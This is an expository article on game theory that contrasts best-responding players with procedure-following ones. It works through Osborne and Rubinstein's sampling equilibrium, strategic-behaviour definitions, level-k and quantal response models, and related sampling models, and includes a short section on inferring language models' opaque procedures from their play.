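# Game-theoretic behaviour of AI agents that follow procedures instead of best-responding to beliefs

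## Beliefs, best responses and procedures

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The standard theory assumes that every player has a belief about what the others will do and can pick the best action given that belief. A smaller literature studies players who instead follow a procedure, meaning a rule that turns what a player has seen or been told into an action. A procedure can be a simple rule, such as trying every action once and keeping the one that gave the best result, or a computer program. It can also be a learning rule, which stays fixed while its outputs change with experience. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because trained systems now act as players and follow procedures that nobody wrote down.

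### A game with two actions

A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and payoffs. For every combination of actions, each player's payoff is a number that is higher the more that player likes the result. The small example used throughout comes from *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998). Two players, Ann and Bob, simultaneously choose between *a* and *b*, and the same payoffs apply to both.

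| Own action | Other plays *a* | Other plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 4 |
| *b* | 3 | 1 |

Each does better by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. Ann cannot see Bob's choice, so the theory gives her a belief, which is a probability distribution over his actions. Write *p* for the probability she attaches to his playing *a*. Her expected payoffs, the averages weighted by those probabilities, are then

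- for *a*: 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*
- for *b*: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given the player's belief. The two lines cross at *p* = 0.75. Ann's best response is *a* when *p* is below 0.75 and *b* when it is above. At exactly 0.75 she is indifferent, so *a*, *b* and any random mixture of the two are all best responses.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Suppose Ann and Bob use the same strategy. They cannot both play *a* for certain, or both play *b* for certain, because either would gain by switching. They must therefore mix, and a mixture is a best response only when both actions have the same expected payoff. This happens when each plays *a* with probability 0.75, which gives each an expected payoff of 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. Ann gains nothing by mixing in these proportions,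 but doing so keeps Bob indifferent between the two actions, and his mixing does the same for her. The game also has two equilibria in which one player plays *a* and gets 4 while the other plays *b* and gets 3. Both players would prefer either of these to the mixed equilibrium, but they would need a way to decide who plays which action.

The source of Ann's belief is a separate question. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that, in the usual interpretation of Nash equilibrium, each player knows the others' actions and doesn't derive them from a theory of how the others behave.

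### Three requirements on a belief

Belief-consistency consists of three requirements, and a player can meet one while failing another. Accuracy means that the belief matches what the other player does. Coherent updating means that the player revises the belief in response to evidence using Bayes' theorem, which scales the weight of each hypothesis in proportion to how probable that hypothesis made the observation. Belief–action consistency means that the action is a best response to the belief.

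Suppose Bob plays *a* nine times in ten. If Ann believes this but still plays *a*, her belief is accurate but her action is wrong, because she averages 2.2 when *b* would earn her 2.8. If Ann instead believes Bob is equally likely to play *a* or *b*, she expects 3 from *a* and 2 from *b*, so playing *a* is a best response to her belief. She still averages 0.6 less per round than *b* would earn her, because her belief is false. An observer who saw only the players' moves and earnings could not tell which of the two mistakes Ann was making.

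Updating can also fail on its own. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is one of two equally likely types, who play *a* with probability 0.9 and 0.3. Her forecast is 0.6 and her best response is *a*. After Bob plays *a* once, the first type is three times as probable as the second, her forecast rises to 0.75, and she is indifferent. After he plays *a* again, the odds are nine to one, the forecast is 0.84, and *b* is the best response. If Ann stays at 0.6 after both observations, she has updated incoherently, even if she keeps best-responding to 0.6 and even if 0.6 happens to be Bob's true rate. Perfect updating does not guarantee accuracy, however. If Bob really plays *a* half the time, neither type is correct, and with enough evidence Ann will become almost certain of the 0.3 type, which fits his play better than the 0.9 type. Her forecast will stay wrong, but this won't reduce her payoff, since *a*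 is the best response to both 0.3 and 0.5.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished two kinds of rationality in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions and constraints, so once the actor's goals are fixed, the environment determines what is rational. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, whose quality depends on the process used. Finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional limits has one substantively rational answer. A large travelling-salesman problem (find the shortest route through many cities) also has an optimal answer, but no computer can search all the routes, so a useful theory of rationality would supply an efficient method for finding a good one.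 In the studies Simon cites, expert chess players seldom examine as many as 100 branches before choosing a move, and they stop searching when they find a move that is good enough.

In games, a player's goal may not determine a choice even with unlimited computing power. Simon traces this problem to Cournot, the nineteenth-century economist who studied markets with only a few producers. Each producer's best output depends on what the others make, so the goal of maximising profit does not by itself determine how much to produce. Cournot resolved this with a procedure in which each firm observes its rivals' quantities and treats them as fixed. Similarly, Ann's goal and the payoff table do not determine which action she should choose without a value of *p*.

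A procedure can also do without *p*. A Nash player works out the consequences of each action from a belief about Bob. Osborne and Rubinstein's players attach a consequence to each action directly, for instance by trying it, and need to know only their own list of actions. Sampling equilibrium is the steady state of a population of such players. The word "procedure" does not imply that the rule is sensible, whereas Simon's "procedurally rational" is a term of approval. But theorists of bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited knowledge and computing power, ask for an explicit rule. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, holds that a model whose agents violate some rationality requirement, with no reasoning procedure to explain the violation, is just a bad model.

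Observed failures are often hard to assign to one of the three requirements. Simon describes experiments in which people predict a random sequence made up of 70% of one symbol and 30% of another. Always guessing the common symbol would be right 70% of the time, but people guess each symbol about as often as it appears, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This result could reflect a failure of belief–action consistency, if people have learned the frequencies and do not act on them. It could also reflect a false belief that people do act on, as in Simon's account, where they take the sequence to have a pattern and try to extrapolate it. The work he reviews also found errors in both directions when people update their beliefs. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people seemed to disregard the prior probabilities, while in the studies that Edwards surveyed, they revised their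 beliefs too little.

### The "as if" problem

When a procedure and a best response yield the same action, observing that action once cannot show which of them produced it. Suppose Ann plays *a*, which is a best response to every belief below 0.75. Several rules that use no beliefs also select *a*, all of which *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) collects from earlier work. The maxmax rule selects the action with the highest possible payoff, which is *a* with 4. The maxmin rule selects the action with the best worst case, which is also *a*, since its lowest payoff is 2 and that of *b* is 1. Minimax regret compares how far each action's payoff could fall below that of the best reply to the other player's action. The largest shortfall is 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*, so this rule also selects *a*.

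Learning can carry the coincidence all the way to equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, count Q-learning among the "best-response learners". Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, and its designers did not have other players in mind. Yet if best-response learners converge when playing one another, they must converge to a Nash equilibrium. Two programs with no representation of an opponent can therefore come to rest exactly where the theory places two players with correct beliefs. (Q-learning produces deterministic policies, so in the example it could settle only at the lopsided equilibria.)

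When predicting behaviour, the difference between following a procedure and maximising is harmless only as long as the situation stays the same. Economists have often treated it as harmless because prediction requires only that people act as if they maximised. If Bob's payoff when both play *a* rises from 2 to 6 and Ann's payoffs stay the same, *a* becomes strictly dominant for Bob, meaning that it gives him a higher payoff than *b* whatever Ann does. Ann will expect *a* and respond with *b* if she thinks about Bob's incentives, but she will still play *a* if she follows maxmax, maxmin or minimax regret, because those procedures use only her own payoffs.

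### A formal line between strategic and nonstrategic

Wright and Leyton-Brown use this kind of comparison to define strategic behavioural models. A behavioural model is a function that assigns to every game a probability distribution over one player's actions. It is *other responsive* if the behaviour differs in at least one pair of games that have the same payoffs for that player but different payoffs for someone else. It is *dominance responsive* if the behaviour differs in every pair of games where an action is strictly dominant in one and strictly dominated in the other (some alternative beats it whatever the others do). A strategic model has both properties. The conditions are deliberately weak. A strategic player need not maximise anything or predict anyone correctly, and the definition does not mention beliefs.

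Their main theorem is that a dominance-responsive model is strategic if and only if it is not elementary. A model is elementary if the player first reduces each outcome to a single number, using the same formula every time, and then chooses in any way based only on those numbers. A further condition rules out formulas that pack two payoffs into the digits of one number. Rules that use only the player's own payoffs are elementary. So, less obviously, is the rule "pick an action that belongs to an outcome with the highest joint payoff". In the original game, the highest total is 7 and occurs when the players choose different actions, so both actions qualify and Ann tosses a coin. After the change to Bob's payoff, the highest total is 8 and occurs when both play *a*, so she plays *a*. She has reacted to Bob's payoffs without any belief about what he will do.

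Ann's rule ignores whether an action is dominant. In a new game, *a* always gives her 3 and Bob 0, and *b* always gives her 0 and Bob 3. Action *a* is dominant for Ann, but it becomes dominated if the payoffs of the two actions are swapped. The players' payoffs add up to 3 in every outcome of both games, so she tosses her coin in both. The general proof that no elementary model is strategic also uses a pair of outcomes that differ for the player but reduce to the same number.

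A player can have beliefs, act on them and still be nonstrategic. If Ann is convinced that everybody tosses a coin, and best-responds to that belief, her choice depends only on her own payoffs and so counts as nonstrategic. Wright and Leyton-Brown mention the related case of a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and a player can compute equilibrium play from one set of payoffs. They also mention that many no-regret learning rules, under which a player does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done, need only the player's own payoffs. They still call a player who computes zero-sum equilibria in this way nonstrategic, reasoning that such a player would treat every game as zero-sum.

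### Level-k and quantal response

Two widely used models relax different assumptions of the standard theory. In the level-k model, as Wright and Leyton-Brown define it, a level-0 player follows a nonstrategic rule, usually choosing at random, and a level-*k* player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is at level *k* − 1. In the example, level 1 expects a coin toss and plays *a*, level 2 expects *a* and plays *b*, level 3 expects *b* and plays *a*, and higher levels continue to alternate. Every player above level 0 is belief–action consistent, but their beliefs need not be accurate. A population with three quarters of its members at level 1 and one quarter at level 2 plays *a* 75% of the time, the same as in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, although none of its members expects 75%.

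*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often, but not always, and have accurate beliefs about each other's error rates. In the common logit version, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power λ times its expected payoff, where λ measures precision. For the example, this gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(3 − 4*p*))). The solution is 0.5 at λ = 0 and about 0.62 at λ = 1, and it approaches 0.75 as λ grows. Any observed frequency from 0.5 up to 0.75 can therefore be fitted perfectly by some λ. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) warn that the logit version may rule out little in symmetric games with two actions. They also prove a stronger result for any finite game. Without assuming that errors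 are both independent and identically distributed across actions, some quantal response equilibrium matches any behaviour in which every action has positive probability. A good fit in one game is then no evidence for the model, and testing it requires an assumption about how errors carry over from one game to another.

### Procedures that nobody wrote

The maxmin rule fits on one line, which shows that it does not use Bob's payoffs. The procedure of a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, is opaque. A vast number of numerical weights fully specify how the model turns the description of a game into an answer, and an engineer with access to them can copy and run the procedure. But training determined the weights, and none is labelled with a meaning such as "probability that Bob plays *a*". Researchers must therefore infer the procedure from the model's behaviour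 or from measurements of its internal activity.

Wright and Leyton-Brown faced a version of the difficulty in their own field. A rule written without reference to beliefs may be equivalent to one that uses them. This is a greater worry when researchers learn the rule from data, because a sceptic can suspect that any candidate rule is really strategic reasoning. Their solution is to write the rule in elementary form, which requires a rule that someone can rewrite. With a trained network, researchers usually have to present games and record its choices instead. If the model's play reliably changes between two games that differ only in Bob's payoffs, that is enough to establish other responsiveness. Dominance responsiveness is a claim about every pair of games, so testing can refute it with a single clear failure but can never prove it, however many tests the model passes.

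A language model also receives its games as text. If it chooses differently when the same payoffs are described in different words, its behaviour is not a function of the game, and the formal definitions do not strictly apply to it. Researchers can ask the model what it expects Bob to do. The same weights produce both this answer and the model's move, but only experiments can show whether the two agree.

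## Sampling equilibrium: choosing what did best when tried

The maxmin rule and its relatives start from a payoff table, but a player can also choose without one by trying each action and keeping the one that turned out best. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a newcomer to a town who has to choose a route to work. She knows that other people use the roads but doesn't know which is most congested, so she drives each route once and from then on takes whichever was fastest. She may miss the best route because she happened to try it on the day of a baseball game. Her car then adds to the traffic that later newcomers meet. A sampling equilibrium is a pattern of traffic that stays the same when every newcomer chooses in this way.

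### One trial of each action

Suppose Ann joins a large population in which a share *p* plays *a*. She tries *a* once and *b* once, each time against a different randomly drawn opponent, and adopts the action that gave the higher payoff. The two trials have four possible outcomes.

| Opponent when she tries *a* | Opponent when she tries *b* | Payoff from *a* | Payoff from *b* | She adopts | Probability |
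|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays *a* | plays *a* | 2 | 3 | *b* | *p*² |
| plays *a* | plays *b* | 2 | 1 | *a* | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| plays *b* | plays *a* | 4 | 3 | *a* | (1 − *p*)*p* |
| plays *b* | plays *b* | 4 | 1 | *a* | (1 − *p*)² |

Ann adopts *b* only if both opponents played *a*, so she adopts *a* with probability 1 − *p*². Newcomers don't change the share of the population playing *a* when this probability equals that share, *p*, so *p* = 1 − *p*². The solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, compared with 0.75 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

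The average payoff in the population is 1 + 5*p* − 4*p*², which is about 2.56 for the samplers and 2.5 at the Nash equilibrium, although none of the samplers is trying to raise the average. An informed individual could do better still by playing *a*, which earns 2.76 on average when *p* is 0.62, while *b* earns 2.24. The 38% of the population who play *b* do so because it happened to do better when they tried it.

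In general, let α be a distribution over the actions, and let w(*x*, α) be the probability that action *x* gives the highest payoff when a player tries every action once, independently, against opponents drawn from α. If several actions tie for the highest payoff, each gets an equal share of the probability. An S(1)-equilibrium, where the 1 is the number of trials per action, is a distribution α for which w(*x*, α) = α(*x*) for every action *x*.

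Osborne and Rubinstein prove that every symmetric game with finitely many actions has such an equilibrium. They use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous function from a simplex to itself maps at least one point to itself. The distributions over a finite list of actions form a simplex. The function that turns α into the list of winning probabilities w(*x*, α) gives another distribution, because those probabilities are never negative and add up to one. The function is continuous because each winning probability is a polynomial in the original probabilities. We can see directly that Ann's game has an equilibrium, because as *p* rises from 0 to 1, 1 − *p*² falls from 1 to 0, so the two must be equal at some point.

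A game can have more than one sampling equilibrium. Suppose *a* yields 4 against *a* and 1 against *b*, while *b* yields 3 against *a* and 2 against *b*. Then *a* does better exactly when the player trying it meets an *a*-player, which happens with probability *p*, the share of *a*-players. So every value of *p* is an equilibrium, and the theory makes no prediction about *p*.

The trials can be real or imagined. In the first interpretation, people enter a large population, try each option and keep using the one that did best. In the second, a single player associates actions with consequences by drawing on similar games, on what she has seen others do or on what she learned at school. Someone about to bargain may associate toughness with victory because being tough worked last time. These associations are random, and Osborne and Rubinstein assume that the probability of her associating an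 action with a consequence equals the probability that the action really has that consequence. They do not explain why the two should match, but they point out that Nash equilibrium needs a parallel assumption, that each player's belief about the other's strategy is correct.

### Correct impressions without a conjecture

Ann's impressions of her actions are therefore unbiased. She associates *a* with a payoff of 4 with probability 1 − *p*, which is how often *a* pays 4. Her beliefs about consequences are correct in this sense, and she takes the action that is best according to them. Her mistake, if it is one, is to act as if each action always gives the payoff she saw in a single draw.

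Ann does not link her two actions through a single conjecture about Bob. In the third row of the table she compares 4 with 3, but no single move by Bob would produce both numbers. If he plays *b* the comparison is 4 against 1, and if he plays *a* it is 2 against 3. A player who compared her actions against one imagined move would adopt *a* only when she imagined Bob playing *b*. The steady state would then satisfy *p* = 1 − *p*, so half the population would play *a*. Such a player has to know how the result depends on both her action and Bob's, while Ann needs to know only which actions she can take.

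An experimenter could observe the effects of this difference. Suppose everybody receives 2 extra points whenever the other player chooses *a*, so that *a* gives 4 points against either action, while *b* gives 5 against *a* and 1 against *b*. Neither player can influence their own bonus, so best responses do not change and the symmetric Nash equilibrium stays at 0.75. But in the third row of the table, Ann now compares 4 with 5 and switches to *b*. She adopts *a* only if she met a *b*-player when she tried *b*, so the S(1)-equilibrium drops to 0.5.

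A change in payoffs can also move the Nash equilibrium without moving S(1). With one trial per action, only the order of the payoffs matters. Raising the 4 in the original table to 40 preserves that order, so S(1) stays at 0.62, but the symmetric Nash equilibrium moves to 0.975.

Shifts like these help with the "as if" problem. A frequency of 0.62 in the original game fits sampling equilibrium, but it also fits a logit quantal response equilibrium with λ near 0.9. The 2-point bonus separates the two explanations. Logit choice depends only on the difference between expected payoffs, which the bonus doesn't change, so under logit the frequency would stay at 0.62.

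### Dominated and duplicated actions

A best-responding player never uses a strictly dominated action, whatever she believes. A sampler may use one if the game has at least three actions. Suppose instead that there are only two actions, that *x* strictly dominates *y*, and that a share *p* of players plays *x*. Then *y* can match or beat *x* only if the player tries them against different opposing actions, and only in one of the two possible orders. The share playing *y* is therefore at most *p*(1 − *p*). That share is also 1 − *p*, so *p* must be 1 and everybody plays *x*. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting strictly dominates cooperating, S(1)-players all defect.

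Osborne and Rubinstein's example with three actions is an exchange of books. Two people own two books each. Each person values each of her own books at 1 and each of the other person's at 3, and decides how many to give away with no promise of anything in return. A player's payoff is 2, plus 3 for every book she receives, minus 1 for every book she gives. Keeping both books is strictly dominant, so nobody gives anything in the only Nash equilibrium. This outcome is also an S(1)-equilibrium, but in another S(1)-equilibrium each person gives no books with probability 0.52, one with probability 0.28 and two with probability 0.20.

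Generosity survives in this equilibrium because some players happen to try giving when their partner is generous. A player who gives away both books and meets an equally generous partner ends up with 6. If she ended up with only 2 when she tried keeping her books, because that partner gave nothing, she concludes that giving is better. The average player gives away 0.68 books and has a payoff of 3.36, compared with 2 when nobody gives.

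A dominated action is never more common in equilibrium than the action that dominates it. The proof swaps the opponents met in the trials of these two actions. This turns any set of trials in which the dominated action does best into an equally likely set in which the dominating action does best.

Samplers also respond to how many times an action is listed. Suppose Ann's game lists *a* twice, under two names. The two copies together still have a weight of 0.75 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium. A sampler, however, tries both copies, so *b* now wins only if its own trial and both trials of *a* all met *a*-players. If *p* is the combined share of the copies, then 1 − *p* = *p*³, and *p* rises from 0.62 to 0.68. Each further copy gives another chance to draw the payoff of 4, so the share playing *b* approaches zero as copies are added. Osborne and Rubinstein find the same effect in a similar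 game.

In other games the procedure leads to the Nash outcome. One is Bertrand competition, in which two sellers with no costs choose prices from a fine grid and the cheaper one serves the whole market. The highest price earns something only if the seller tried it against a rival who also charged it. Even then, the next price down sometimes does better, because the seller may have tried it against a rival charging the highest price and captured all the buyers. The probability of choosing the highest price is therefore smaller than the share of sellers charging it, unless that share is zero. In equilibrium the two must be equal, so no seller charges the highest price. The same argument then rules out the next price, and so on until only the lowest remains.

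A similar elimination happens in Hotelling's location game, where two competitors choose positions on a line and each customer goes to the nearer one. An end position can at best tie with the middle, and only if the player met a rival at one of the ends when trying it and a rival in the middle when trying the middle. The ends drop out, then the positions next to them, until only the middle is left. Nash play in either game is therefore no evidence that the players have beliefs about their rivals.

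Sampling sometimes selects among Nash equilibria. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, a seller names a price of 1, 2 or 3 for a good worth 4 to the buyer, and the buyer names the most she will pay. They trade at the seller's price if it does not exceed her limit. Any pair of matching numbers is a Nash equilibrium, but in the only S(1)-equilibrium both name 3. A buyer chooses a limit of 1 only if she met a seller asking 1 when she tried it, and even then she may have done equally well with a higher limit. Buyers therefore name 1 less often than sellers do. A seller chooses a price of 1 only if he met a buyer with a limit of 1 when he tried 2, so sellers name 1 no more often than buyers do. These two conditions can both hold only if nobody names 1, and the same reasoning then rules out 2.

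### More trials

A more careful player tries each action *K* times and adopts the one with the highest total payoff. An S(*K*)-equilibrium is a distribution of play that stays the same when players follow this rule. With two or more trials of each action, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order, because the player adds them up.

In Ann's game, let *X* be the number of *a*-players she meets in her *K* trials of *a*, and *Y* the number she meets in her *K* trials of *b*. Action *a* totals 4*K* − 2*X* and action *b* totals *K* + 2*Y*, so *a* has the higher total when *X* + *Y* is less than 1.5*K*. With two trials of each action, she adopts *b* if all four opponents play *a*, tosses a coin if exactly three do, and otherwise adopts *a*. The steady state satisfies *p* = 1 − *p*² + *p*²(1 − *p*)², which gives *p* of about 0.64. As *K* grows, *p* approaches 0.75 slowly, reaching only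 about 0.72 with 50 trials of each action.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if a sequence of S(*K*)-equilibria converges to a distribution α as *K* grows, then α is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Suppose it is not. Then α gives positive weight to some action *x* even though another action *y* has a higher expected payoff against α. By the law of large numbers, average payoffs over many trials settle near expected payoffs, so the probability that *x* does at least as well as *y* shrinks to zero. This remains true when the opponents come from the S(*K*)-equilibrium instead of α, because the two distributions become arbitrarily close. But the weight on *x* in an S(*K*)-equilibrium is the probability that *x* does best, so it also shrinks to zero, which contradicts α giving *x* positive weight.

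Not every Nash equilibrium is the limit of such a sequence. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a game with a safe action that always pays 1 and two risky ones, *M* and *B*. Each risky action pays 1 against the safe action, 0 against itself and 2 against the other risky action. Any distribution with equal weights on *M* and *B* is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, including everybody playing safe. As the number of trials grows, all sampling equilibria approach one quarter safe and three eighths for each risky action. All three actions have the same expected payoff there, but the safe one does best in the trials only when both risky ones average less than 1, which happens to each with probability of about one half.

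Trying each action more times before choosing can leave everybody worse off. Suppose both actions yield 0 if the other player chooses the top action, but if the other player chooses the bottom action, the top action yields 2 and the bottom action yields 1. When players try each action once, a share of 2 − √2, about 0.59, choose the top action, and the average payoff is about 0.66. With more trials, players recognise more reliably that the top action is never worse, so nearly all of them choose it and the average payoff falls towards zero.

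### Procedural equilibrium

Osborne and Rubinstein's general framework covers many rules besides trying and comparing. It attaches to each action the lottery of payoffs that the action yields against the current distribution of play. A choice function *C* takes the list of lotteries and returns a probability for each action. A *C*-procedural equilibrium is a distribution of play α such that applying *C* to the lotteries generated by α gives back α. For S(1), *C* draws once from every lottery and picks the action with the highest payoff drawn. The framework also covers the logit rule and an older rule that Osborne and Rubinstein take from Rosenthal (1989), in which the difference between two actions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between their expected payoffs. With a constant of proportionality of 1, Rosenthal's rule gives action *a* a probability of two thirds in Ann's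 game.

Nash equilibrium cannot be derived from a choice function that selects an action from a list of lotteries. Consider two games with actions *a* and *b*. In the first, each player gets 1 unless both play *b*, in which case each gets 0. In the second, each player gets 1 unless both play *a*, in which case each gets 0. The only symmetric Nash equilibrium is for both to play *a* in the first game and for both to play *b* in the second. Yet a player whose opponent plays the equilibrium action faces the same list of lotteries in both games, because either action gives 1 for certain. A choice function must select the same action from the same list, so it cannot select *a* in the first game and *b* in the second.

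A Nash strategy must be a best response, and it must also be the belief that makes the other player's strategy a best response. Ann's 75–25 mixture meets both conditions, the second by keeping Bob indifferent. Nothing in a rule based only on Ann's own prospects would lead her to choose that mixture.

### Sampling what other people do

*Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2003) models players who know the payoff table. Each player sees the actions of a few others, treats this sample as an exact picture of the population, and chooses a best response to it. This is action sampling, unlike the payoff sampling of the 1998 model. In both models, an equilibrium is a distribution of actions that reproduces itself, and Brouwer's theorem shows that one exists.

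Action samplers form beliefs about the other players from a small sample of their actions, and act consistently on those beliefs. Each belief is usually inaccurate, but across the population the samples average out to the true distribution of actions. Action samplers never use strictly dominated actions. Listing an action twice does not change how often it is chosen in total, and a bonus that depends only on the other player's choice has no effect.

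In Ann's original game, however, the two kinds of sampling are hard to tell apart. An action sampler plays *b* only if more than three quarters of her sample played *a*. With one observation the equilibrium is 0.5. With two it satisfies *p* = 1 − *p*², the equation that defined S(1). For every *K*, S(*K*) coincides in this game with action sampling from 2*K* observations, provided that action samplers also toss a coin when they are indifferent. This is because Bob's switching from *b* to *a* lowers Ann's payoff from *a* by 2 points and raises her payoff from *b* by 2 points, so an *a*-player counts equally against *a* whether Ann is trying *a* or *b*. With the bonus, the two procedures no longer coincide, as action samplers with two observations stay at 0.62 while S(1)-players move to 0.5.

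Action sampling can give sharper predictions about voting than Nash equilibrium. When everybody knows how the others will vote, a single vote almost never matters, so nearly any election result can be a Nash equilibrium. In the sampling model there are three candidates, and each voter asks two people how they will vote. A left-wing voter who finds one supporter of the centre and one of the right switches to the centre, and so does a right-wing voter who finds one supporter of the centre and one of the left. If the two wings are equally large, the centrist wins outright when more than one seventh of the electorate prefers him and loses when fewer do. He gets no votes if nobody prefers him. These results depend on the response rule. Osborne and Rubinstein note that if voters instead deserted their favourite only when it was the least popular candidate in the sample, a centrist with no real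 supporters could take a third of the vote in an evenly split society.

Taking a sample of two at face value is poor statistics. In *Statistical Inference in Games*, Salant and Cherry (2020) let players draw more careful inferences, including by Bayesian updating from a prior. In their main model, each member of a large population decides whether to do something that becomes costlier as more people do it, such as driving to work. The personal benefit θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, and the cost is *f*(α), where α is the share who drive.

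Suppose *f*(α) = α⁴. If everybody knew α, people with θ above α⁴ would drive, so α = 1 − α⁴ and about 72% of the population would drive. Now suppose each person observes one other. Those who see a non-driver conclude that the roads are empty and drive, while those who see a driver conclude that everybody drives and stay at home. Then α = 1 − α, so half the population drives. The share rises to about 60% with two observations and about 64% with three.

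The shortfall arises even though the estimates are right on average. Because the cost curve is convex, an overestimate of the traffic raises the expected cost more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Salant and Cherry prove that this model has exactly one equilibrium for each sample size and inference procedure. If inference is unbiased, fewer people act than in the Nash equilibrium when the cost is convex but not a straight line, and more people act when it is concave.

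Allowing for uncertainty about α does not eliminate the gap between the result and Nash equilibrium. A person who has seen one driver and one non-driver expects a cost of 1/16 if she treats α as exactly one half, but 1/5 if she regards every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If people reason in the second way, the share who drive falls from 60% to 57%. Among unbiased procedures, taking the sample at face value gives the result closest to Nash equilibrium.

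In a market, the effect can go in either direction. If producers estimate total supply from a few others' decisions, and price falls steeply at low volumes and gently at high ones, they produce too much and the price is lower than in the standard competitive equilibrium. If price falls gently at low volumes and steeply at high ones, they produce too little. Salant and Cherry also find that sampling changes who acts. With correct shared beliefs, the people who drive are those who gain most from it. In the example above, when each person observes only one other, the decision depends entirely on whom they happened to see.

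Sampling error and error in choosing can also interact. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) studies players who observe *k* others and then make a logit choice based on the sample. When *k* is large, the population behaves almost as if players had observed everyone but had slightly different payoffs, with a bonus for actions whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of the alternatives. In a game with two actions and payoffs like Ann's, the bonus favours the less popular action and moves play towards an even split. An analyst who fitted ordinary logit choice to such data would mistake part of the sampling error for error in choosing.

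Small samples can also decide which equilibrium a population reaches. Osawa considers a coordination game in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the first action, or for everyone to choose the second. With samples of up to three observations, there is only one sampling equilibrium, and the whole population chooses the first action as the logit noise vanishes. This is because a player who sees the first action even once in three observations finds it at least as attractive as the second. With four or more observations and little noise, there are three sampling equilibria.

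### Where the observations come from

Under payoff sampling, a person tries every action the same number of times, however rarely other people choose it. Osborne and Rubinstein considered a variant of the 1998 model in which people learn from others' experience instead of their own trials, but saw that this would be a problem if nobody had taken some of the actions. *Representative Sampling Equilibrium* (Danenberg and Spiegler, 2023) models a milder form of the problem, in which people have less evidence about less popular actions. For example, a traveller who asks friends about two hotels will hear more about the one where more of them have stayed. Spiegler had earlier studied firms that compete for customers who sample each product only once.

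Suppose everybody gets a better stay on average at hotel *B* than at hotel *A*, and the difference is *t* times the standard deviation of a single visit's quality. Each traveller hears about *n* visits, divided between the hotels in proportion to their popularity, and picks the hotel with the higher average. In equilibrium, the share *q* choosing *B* satisfies *q* = Φ(*t*√(*nq*(1 − *q*))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As *B*'s share rises above one half, travellers hear fewer reports about *A*, so *A*'s average becomes noisier and more likely to exceed *B*'s by chance.

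With *t* = 1 and 30 reports, about 7.5% of travellers choose the worse hotel, compared with only 0.3% if they had heard 15 reports about each. The mistakes vanish as *n* grows, but so slowly that having plenty of data is a weak reason to expect best responses when the data come from other people's choices.

In all these models the total number of observations is a fixed parameter. *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (Gonçalves, 2022) instead lets players choose when to stop sampling. They start with a prior over their opponents' behaviour and gather observations one at a time, and each observation reduces their payoff. The remaining randomness in their play comes from their rational decision to stop before they are certain.

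### Players who understand the game

*Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) assigns payoff sampling to agents who do not know the payoff table or cannot see what their opponents did. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) describes action sampling as plausible for players who know the table and can think strategically but do not know how common each action is. This division raises an objection to S(1) in the many applications where players know the rules, because someone who understands the game should not reason like Ann.

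A payoff sampler ignores the fact that an opponent she meets while trying one action is also evidence about how well the other would do. Suppose that, in the version of Ann's game with the bonus, she meets a *b*-player when she tries *a* and gets 4, then meets an *a*-player when she tries *b* and gets 5. As a payoff sampler, she adopts *b*. If she knew the payoff table, she could infer from the 5 that her second opponent played *a*. If she had also seen her first opponent's move, she would have observed each action once. Her best estimate of *p* would then be one half, and *a* would be the best response.

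Osborne and Rubinstein accept much of this. They describe their players as people who do not know how the outcome depends on everyone's actions, or who do not appreciate why this matters. They say that S(1) makes sense in the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue, only if both fail to understand the game's structure. They defend this by arguing that such ignorance is common. A person who does not know how her payoffs arise can do little except try actions and see what happens, and one who could work it out may not notice the connection.

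In *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) apply the procedure even to players who know the payoffs and hold an explicit belief. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *x* imagines one encounter for each of her own actions, drawing the other's move at random with that probability each time, and picks the action with the better imagined result. She has everything she needs to compute a best response but does not compute it, so the only failure is one of belief–action consistency.

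In Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, both lose, and the defector loses more. A sampler who believes the other player will cooperate with probability *x* cooperates unless the imagined opponent defects in both trials. The sampler therefore cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)², which exceeds *x* unless the sampler is certain what the other player will do. If the cooperator loses 1 and the defector loses 2, an expected-payoff maximiser with *x* = 0.2 always defects, while the sampler cooperates 36% of the time. They conclude that evolution could favour the less rational player.

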